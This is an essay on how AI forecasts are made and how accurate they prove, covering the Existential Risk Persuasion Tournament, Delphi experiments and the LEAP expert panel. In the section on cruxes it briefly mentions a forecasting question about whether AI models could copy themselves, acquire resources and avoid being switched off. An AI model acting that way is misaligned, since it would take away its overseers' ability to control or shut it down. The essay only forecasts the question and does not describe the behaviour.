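In February 2024, Elon University in North Carolina published the results of a canvass, or open invitation to comment, that asked technology experts about the impact of AI by 2040. The organisers, Lee Rainie and Janna Anderson, collected mostly short essays. They grouped these by theme and published them at length alongside a poll of the American public. One theme was that people will have to rethink what it means to be human.

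Experts can explain more in essays like these than in Grace's questionnaire. A forecast of 2047 for HLMI doesn't include the expert's reasons or describe daily life the year before. An essayist can describe how one change might lead to another, for example how reliance on AI tutors could leave teachers with less experience of explaining things, and other experts can then examine each step. Essayists also raise subjects that the organisers never thought of, which makes their essays good raw material for a later questionnaire, as the interviews were in the twelve-person study of computing in 2040.

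Nobody will be able to score the essays in 2040, because most of their statements give no probability and they have no resolution criteria. A claim that AI "may" weaken human judgement can't be proved wrong, and two judges could disagree about whether people had rethought what it means to be human.

Counting how often a theme comes up in the essays shows only how many people chose to write about it. If 40 essays out of 200 mention job losses, the other 160 writers might think job losses certain and too obvious to mention, or might not expect any. The people who accept such an invitation are also likely to enjoy writing about the future, and many sign their essays, which gives them a reason to be interesting as well as accurate.

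Verbal answers can still be useful as forecasts if researchers attach numbers to the words. Grace's team did this when it asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Respondents picked from phrases with stated ranges, and 35% chose "unlikely", defined as a 10% to 40% chance, while 26% chose "very unlikely", defined as less than 10%. A judge in 2028 will still have to decide what counts as a true reason, but will know how confident the respondents were. Elon's organisers could similarly turn one of their themes into a forecast by asking every contributor for the chance that, when a standard reasoning test is repeated in 2040, adults will score at least 10% lower than they did in 2024.

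## Whether discussion between forecasters improves forecasts

Grace's respondents answered alone, so none of them could learn from a colleague who knew more or had read the question more carefully. Discussion might have removed some contradictions in their answers. It can also lead people to agree on a wrong date, as happened with RAND's forecast of an IQ machine. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which it paid experts and superforecasters to argue with one another, and the dates for some of their forecasts have since passed.

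### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some about the next two years and others about human extinction by 2100. The experts included 32 who worked on AI and smaller groups who worked on biological, nuclear and climate risks.

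The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts, compared arguments and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to address each other's arguments directly. Finally, each team read another team's written case, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Unlike the panellists in a Delphi study, participants could reply to one another in comment threads. But everyone kept their own forecast throughout, and teams did not have to agree on a number.

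Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. This gave people a reason to explain themselves well, but it did not directly reward them for changing their minds, and teammates may vote for an argument because they already agree with it.

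*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. For years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers scored them on those predictions. Someone who thought extinction 10% likely could report that, correctly predict that the superforecasters would say less than 1%, and earn a good score. The method rewards participants for understanding the other side's views, even if their own forecasts don't change.

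### How little the two groups converged

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians from the end of the tournament. Catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction included the population falling below 5,000.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
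| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Even the experts' 0.35% for 2030 is far below the averages of 10% or more that Saeri's panel gave for most of its risks. Different definitions of catastrophe probably explain much of the difference. The experts' threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, whereas Saeri's panel could count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

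Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's forecasts much in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed. Participants in the tournament will not have to answer for their forecasts about 2100, whereas a wrong forecast of a 2024 benchmark score may soon embarrass the person who made it.

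Some participants later gave more mundane reasons, saying that superforecasters and experts met only after many weeks of work, when enthusiasm had faded, and that complicated disagreements were slow to work through in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagreed about AI risk because they had not engaged enough. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The institute reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their views converged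 very little.

Each group also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change its forecast. One was whether an independent testing organisation would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if that happened, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. The participants expected even the best of the short-term questions to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

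The discussion did more to show what the two groups disagreed about. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They gave chances of 30% and 40% respectively that AI would cause one of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who saw only the forecasts of 0.1% and 25% might have concluded that the sceptics thought AI harmless.

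### The forecasts that came due by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from September 2025, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. Three are language models' scores on MATH (contest math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school pupils.

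| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts' advantage was sometimes small. If the Olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have got 0.25 (lower is better). The four results are also closely related. Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the language models of the next three years raised all four scores. Anyone who underestimated those models would therefore have missed all four outcomes.

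The climate technology forecasts erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts were closer on AI but further off on both of these technologies. This may be because specialists expect faster progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. They may also have known more about AI, but there are too few questions to separate the two explanations.

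Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat either of two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so "no change" was usually a good answer, though it would have been a poor one for the AI tests.

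Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The gain in accuracy is a strong reason to ask many people, but not a reason to have them talk to each other, since a researcher can take the median of forecasts from people who have never met.

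The organisers had also hoped that the resolved questions would help to settle whom to believe about 2100, but they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected an unclear result when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris a year earlier. He and his colleagues had compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups' short-run forecasts hardly differed, so events in 2024 could do little to show which group was more accurate.

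Higher reciprocal scores were associated with lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of the experts who best predicted other people's forecasts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters earned higher scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know one another. That skill may have little to do with predicting events accurately.

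More evidence will come in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance.

### Dalkey's experiments with known answers

All the participants went through the same four stages, so there was no comparable group that skipped the discussion. To measure how feedback affects accuracy, a researcher needs questions whose answers can be checked immediately, and preferably some people who receive no feedback. Dalkey ran such experiments at RAND in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked them things they were unlikely to know but could estimate, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965.

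The students answered about 20 questions in each experiment, saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers, and answered again. Their answers moved closer together, as answers had in most of the earlier trials that Dalkey described in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968). The second-round median was closer to the truth than the first on 89 questions, further away on 51, and no better or worse on 80. The median therefore improved in 64% of the cases where accuracy changed, but in only 40% of all cases. None of the 11 groups had more medians that got worse than medians that got better.

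The answers converged much more than they improved. In the first round, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers, so the spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. A narrow range in the last round of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same range among people who answered independently, whatever a statistical test of convergence shows.

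Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with. Suppose the true answer is 100, two holdouts average 90 and three swingers average 40, so the group's mean is 60. If each swinger moves halfway to that mean, the swingers' average rises to 50 and the group's mean rises to 66, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned a new fact. But if the true answer is 30, the swingers were more accurate to begin with, and the same change moves the group's mean further from the truth.

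The median is harder to shift than the mean because it changes only if somebody crosses it. In the invented panel on Rome's taxis nobody did, so the median stayed at 2036 even though the range halved. Dalkey's medians did improve, so some people must have moved past the middle answer, more often than not in the right direction. He compared this to two forces, a strong pull towards the median and a much weaker pull towards the truth, but he could not explain the second. Perhaps people who saw that others disagreed with them thought again and remembered something relevant.

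Groups that began with a large error improved most, while those that were already very accurate tended to get worse, since almost any change moved them away from the correct answer. This limits the finding's practical use, because a researcher asking about 2040 doesn't know how large the panel's initial error is.

In a variation relevant to studies that collect quantile forecasts, Dalkey asked 30 people for a low, a middle and a high estimate, corresponding to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. The median of their middle estimates then improved on 10 questions and got worse on only one, a larger improvement than in any of his other experiments. The experiment had no control group, so the result may be luck, but it is plausible that people find it easier to change their minds when they have just written down how unsure they are.

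Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of 20 questions by repeated questionnaire and half in a structured discussion meant to end in agreement. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was closer on seven. A fair coin would produce 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that questionnaires work better. In a second experiment, 23 people first received the usual feedback, which improved eight medians and worsened four. They then talked in groups of two or three, which improved nine and worsened eight.

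Another researcher, Campbell, used real forecasts instead of almanac questions. Graduate students predicted 16 economic indicators, some in Delphi groups and others in groups that used whatever method they liked. Dalkey reports that the Delphi groups did better on 13 indicators and the other groups did better on two. Afterwards Campbell had all the groups meet and agree on answers to a few of the questions. The meetings made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven of nine cases, but improved the other groups' answers in six of nine. Discussion may therefore improve forecasts when people have not yet pooled what they know and make them worse when they have.

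### Delphi panels against averages and meetings

In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright looked at studies that compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of a simple average, either of the same panel's first-round answers or of answers from people who never interacted. By their count, twelve studies favoured Delphi, two favoured the average, and two were ties. The twelve studies that favoured Delphi include several kinds of result.

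| Result for Delphi compared with a simple average | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly more accurate | 5 |
| More accurate more often than not, or not significantly so | 5 |
| More accurate only under some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

The evidence favours Delphi, but less decisively than the count of twelve to two suggests. Delphi's advantage was uncertain, conditional or absent in 11 of the 16 studies, and two of the five clearest successes may be separate analyses of the same data. The count also gives small and large experiments the same weight, and does not show how much accuracy improved.

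In one of the two studies that had results unfavorable to Delphi, feedback made the panels less accurate than their first-round averages on seven of eight items. In the other, accuracy fell over the rounds on three out of four items.

People may improve their forecasts simply because they answer twice. To test this, some experimenters asked a control group to reconsider its answers without seeing anyone else's. According to Rowe and Wright, these experiments suggest that feedback was either unnecessary or harmful. If so, part of the improvement credited to Delphi comes from reconsidering, which is much easier to arrange. But Rowe and Wright add that most of the experimenters gave participants only averages, without the reasons that a full Delphi would include.

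Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one, and about the same in two. In another study, they did better on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. Rowe and Wright suspect that the forecasting questions may just have been harder. They also caution that the groups in these experiments were much simpler than real committees, whose members often know one another and have interests to defend.

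A compromise is to let people estimate privately, discuss their estimates, and then estimate privately again. The persuasion tournament followed much the same pattern, but the discussion was in writing and lasted months. Some experiments found this approach more accurate than Delphi, others found no difference, and one found Delphi more accurate. Rowe and Wright prefer Delphi because it costs less, since the panel doesn't have to meet in one place.

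### Sackman's critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of the Delphi method came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications, and recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound. He expanded the report into a book, *Delphi Critique*, the following year.

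Sackman's main criticism was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Researchers tell panellists where the middle of the group's answers lies, invite them to reconsider, and then present the resulting agreement as a finding. In the classical procedure, only panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range have to justify them, so a panellist can avoid extra work by moving towards the middle. Japan's NISTEP said openly that the aim of its second round was convergence.

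He also complained that vague questions led to ambiguous results and that researchers had no consistent rule for deciding who counted as an expert. In many cases, he said, experts' answers were indistinguishable from those of laypeople. He objected too that panellists made snap judgements on complex issues. Dalkey had described much the same thing as an advantage, calling Delphi a quick way to "cream the tops of the heads" of knowledgeable people.

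Helmer, who had helped create the Delphi method, called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based largely on misconception. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a 1975 issue to the dispute. Rowe and Wright (1996) later observed that much of the criticism of Delphi concerned the lack of evidence that it worked and the poor conduct of early studies. Poor conduct is a weak reason to abandon a method, because a badly worded questionnaire would spoil an ordinary survey too. Sackman wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He had compared Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, but not systematically with other forecasting methods.

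A more serious criticism of the Delphi method was the lack of evidence for it, which later experiments addressed only in part. According to the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, few researchers had tested the method's validity, and their reports often left out important test conditions. Many of the tests also used students and almanac questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a panel of engineers can forecast a technology 15 years ahead.

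Dalkey's own figures support Sackman on conformity. Students shifted their answers toward the median far more strongly than toward the truth, even though they were anonymous and had nothing to gain by agreeing. Yet the medians improved more often than they got worse, because the students who changed their answers tended to know less. Conformity and better accuracy can therefore occur together. Sackman asked whether researchers should also publish the full spread of first-round answers. They should, because only the first-round answers are independent.

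### When revision helps

Whether feedback improves forecasts depends on the type of feedback. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, one group reconsidered their forecasts without feedback, another saw the average forecasts, and a third saw other people's reasons but not the averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which tended not to improve accuracy.

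In a controlled test, Dalkey had found that groups who shared reasons became no more accurate than a group that saw only the statistics. People whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers gave their reasons, and the group read a summary before answering again. However, he used almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa, and students guessing at the answers have few good reasons to share. Another difference is that Dalkey collected reasons only from people with extreme answers. Rowe and Wright say that researchers still need to compare this method with asking everyone.

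Feedback also works better when panellists know something about the subject. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment in which staff of a computing company and naval personnel answered questions from both fields. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate in its own field and less accurate in the other. In another study, students predicted the winning margins of college football games, and the Delphi procedure helped more with a game they knew more about. People who know nothing about a question have no reason to resist the group's average, even if the rest of the group knows nothing about it either.

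The panellists also need to know different things. One of the two ties in the comparison with simple averages came from an experiment in which everybody had received the same information, so they had no new facts to share. An AI panel can be in nearly the same position if its members all follow the same company announcements and test results. Adding a hospital manager or an electricity planner might then improve a forecast about the use of AI in 2040 more than another round of discussion among AI researchers.

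In one study, panels became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. This is mildly encouraging for surveys that ask for the year of a milestone, but less so for surveys that ask for the chance of a catastrophe. Further rounds bring diminishing returns. One experiment found gains up to the third round and losses after it, and another found gains up to the fourth. Rowe and Wright therefore think three structured rounds are usually enough.

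The remaining condition, from Dalkey's example, is that less accurate people should move more than accurate ones. In the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters would have done better on the AI tests by moving towards the experts, while the experts would have done better on hydrogen and carbon capture by moving towards the superforecasters. Nobody could have known this for certain in 2022, and a rule of deferring to the experts would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened those on climate technology.

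Self-assessment might help to identify which forecasters should change their answers. Dalkey found that when students rated their own competence on each question, the average rating was a meaningful indicator of the group's accuracy. But Rowe and Wright list several later studies in which self-ratings were unrelated to actual expertise, and they recommend giving everyone equal weight. Past accuracy would be a better guide, but few people forecasting 2040 have a record on similar questions over a similar length of time. Researchers can at least keep each person's first and last answers, and the reasons for any change, so that a judge in 2040 can work out whose answers moved in the right direction.

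## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its forecasts for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a track record for forecasters of 2040, who lack one. Since June 2025 it has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Some questions resolve within months and others in 2040, so researchers will be able to check whether panellists who are accurate on the early questions differ from the others in their 2040 forecasts. The institute found no link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts in its 2022 tournament, but it had only a few AI results to check.

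### The panellists and their pay

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The researchers wanted experts whom a policymaker would consult. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the company employees work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel is broader than Grace's group of respondents, who all publish AI research. This breadth helps because many of the questions about 2040 concern electricity, medicine or social life.

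Each survey has five or six questions. Panellists see past figures and resolution criteria, then make their forecasts and explain them in writing. These explanations totalled 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. If all 339 experts completed every survey, their fees alone would total $678,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, lists $1,071,000 over two years towards the project.

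The institute also gives prizes for accurate forecasts, which it scores with proper scoring rules, and for well-argued reasons. People and language models judge the reasons using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that participants can't tailor their answers to them. Paying participants seems to make them more attentive. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, whereas Grace's whole questionnaire took about 16. But an accuracy prize can't do much to improve forecasts about 2040, because it couldn't be awarded for 15 years.

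### Correcting for who accepted

The researchers listed 4,013 people across the four fields, and 280 of them (7%) took part. In industry, 57 of 1,640 (3.5%) did. With so few people accepting, the panel could easily differ from the experts it is meant to represent, and Murphy and colleagues found two large differences.

The first gap concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to wherever they will improve the world most. People with ties to it made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The researchers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has had funding from the movement. The second gap concerned staff of the leading AI laboratories, who made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

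The researchers corrected for both by giving some people's answers more weight than others. Correcting only for effective altruism would give each respondent with ties to it a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else 86/72, or about 1.2. Correcting only for laboratory staff would give them a weight of 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else about 0.9. Because adjusting for one trait changes the other's share, the researchers used a procedure called raking, which adjusts for each trait in turn and repeats until all are close to their targets. They also included age, gender, continent, education and experience, and gave the four fields equal weight. After weighting, effective altruists made up 12% of the first survey's respondents and laboratory staff 16%. The panel's median is the answer with half of the total weight below it.

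The weights hardly changed the main results. This suggests that effective altruists had not pulled the forecasts far in one direction, because halving their influence would then have changed the results noticeably. The evidence is weaker for laboratory staff, who numbered only about 27 (8 per cent of 339). Weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded, so if the staff who found time for a monthly survey differ from their colleagues in other ways, counting each of them more than twice increases the bias.

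### The 2025 forecasts for 2040

The panel answered these questions in August and September 2025. The figures are the experts' median forecasts.

| Question | Starting point | 2030 | 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of US electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 0% | 5% | 25% |
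| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | None solved by AI | 20% | 60% |

In the electricity forecast, AI's share rises from 1% in 2024 to 7% in 2030, growing by about 38% a year, and then to 12% in 2040, growing by less than 6% a year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the second survey, panellists with high forecasts pointed to the money already committed to data centres. Those with low forecasts expected more efficient chips, a shortage of transmission lines, or investors losing patience. The lowest quarter of experts expected 8% or less in 2040, and the highest quarter expected more than 20%.

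Nobody publishes an official figure for AI's share of electricity use, and the 1% starting point is the institute's own estimate. The question will resolve using credible reports if any exist, and otherwise with help from at least three specialists. The specialists would have to estimate how much of a data centre's work is AI, so the result might not be precise enough to show whether a forecast of 10% or 14% was closer.

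The companionship question has better data, but the wording of the polls it relies on may vary. The 6% comes from a July 2025 poll that let respondents decide what "companionship" meant. The resolution criteria also allow polls that ask about emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. More people would probably say yes to that longer list, so the figure could rise even if nobody's habits changed. The institute says that if it has to run its own poll, it will keep the wording close to that of earlier polls.

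The superforecasters' forecast for drugs was unusually high. They expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales in 2040, compared with 25% for the experts and 15% for the public. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its developer made significant use of AI techniques in finding it. Some panellists expected AI to be a standard tool by 2040. If so, most new drugs could qualify, even those for which AI made little difference.

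The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, has offered $1 million each since 2000. When the panel answered, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The experts' median forecasts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 30% or less and another quarter 81% or more.

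Many of the doubters based their argument on the past rate of one solution in 25 years. At a steady 4% a year, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' first two figures are almost the same, so the median forecast implied hardly any acceleration before 2030. The match is partly luck, because the past rate counts solutions by people and the panel was asked about AI. The median forecast then rises from 20% in 2030 to 60% in 2040, which implies an even chance of a solution during that decade if none came before it, higher than the past rate would give.

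### The update of spring 2026

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked how important AI will be by 2040, a question from its first survey. The question uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies somewhat as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at 10.

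Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. These changes are modest after nine months of rapid progress. Only 15% of participants raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Experts gave level 9 or above an average chance of 32% in the first survey and 35% in the eighth. The institute will not score these answers because it considers the question too subjective to resolve.

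The median AGI date of 2050 comes from the same survey and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional probability.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance, which assumes AGI arrives at all, is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median date is about 2057 or 2058. The overall chance by 2040 is a little over 20%. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival, so their median date of 2047 corresponds to a 40% overall chance by then. These calculations assume that people who doubt AGI will ever arrive would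 otherwise give much the same dates as the rest. If the doubters also expect it later, the true figures for the panel would be somewhat different.

The median expert therefore gives AGI less than an even chance of arriving by 2050, so a newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be inaccurate. LEAP's date is also later than the 2047 that Grace's respondents gave for HLMI, even though HLMI covers physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. LEAP's panellists had seen two and a half more years of progress, so the difference probably comes more from the wording and the choice of experts than from any change in the evidence.

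The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon of AI models, a measure from the research group METR. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours, however quickly the model itself works. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030.

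These two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means a doubling about every seven months, but reaching 8 hours four years later means a doubling only about every three years. Some experts may have expected a sudden slowdown, for example because of a chip shortage. The question format may also have contributed, since the institute named a date and asked for a length in the first forecast, then named a length and asked for a date in the second. Grace's surveys show how much such a switch can matter. The superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour mark, which is more consistent with their forecast of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026.

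### Forecasts that events overtook

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be right only if the record rose by no more than another 18 minutes in the rest of the year.

Several other LEAP forecasts were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He is a LEAP panellist, so he could check his own answers as well as other people's.

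| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
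| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% at the time of the first survey, and the median expert's forecast implied a gain of about ten percentage points a year, but models gained 75 points in little more than a year. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. The public did worse, with a median forecast of 50%. Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most but still far too low.

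Todd attributes his own errors to two assumptions. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to fall back partway to the older, slower trend. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Many panellists may have made the second mistake, because past scores near the bottom of the scale look almost flat on a chart.

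The forecasts about work missed because the institute showed panellists a starting figure that was probably too low. The figure, 2%, came from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, but a later version of that study implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Panellists who expected 4% by the end of 2025 thought they were forecasting a doubling in little more than a year, when the figure had probably been that high before the survey began. Showing people past data usually helps them, but here it introduced the same error into hundreds of forecasts.

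Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In his view, when company heads promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well. The panel had been much more sceptical of the company heads. Murphy and colleagues list some of these leaders' predictions, including one from January 2025 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

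Todd's scorecard leans towards underestimates because of its timing. In 2026, a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low, but not too high. If daily use of AI companions stalls at 8%, nobody will be able to mark the forecast of 15% wrong until the end of the decade. Of the forecasts in the table, only the one about work had come due. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

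A different set of forecasters did well over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and models reached 82%. On a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Forecasting test results a year ahead seems manageable, though these forecasts were still a little too cautious. The five-year forecasts were off by much more, which is discouraging for anyone relying on the forecasts for 2040.

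Capability may also be a poor guide to adoption. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of LEAP's superforecasters compared capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected driverless taxis to take over almost completely in the end, but thought that having to expand city by city, under new regulations in each, would keep their share below 7% in 2027. On that view, AI could pass every test in 2026 and the forecasts for electricity, drugs and companionship could still be about right.

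### The Millennium question after Riemann

In autumn 2026 AI helped to solve one of the remaining Millennium problems and may have solved another. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

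Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Grace's team asked AI researchers about such problems in its 2024 survey, and AI Impacts has now released the results. Todd reports that the median forecast was about 2054. He gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

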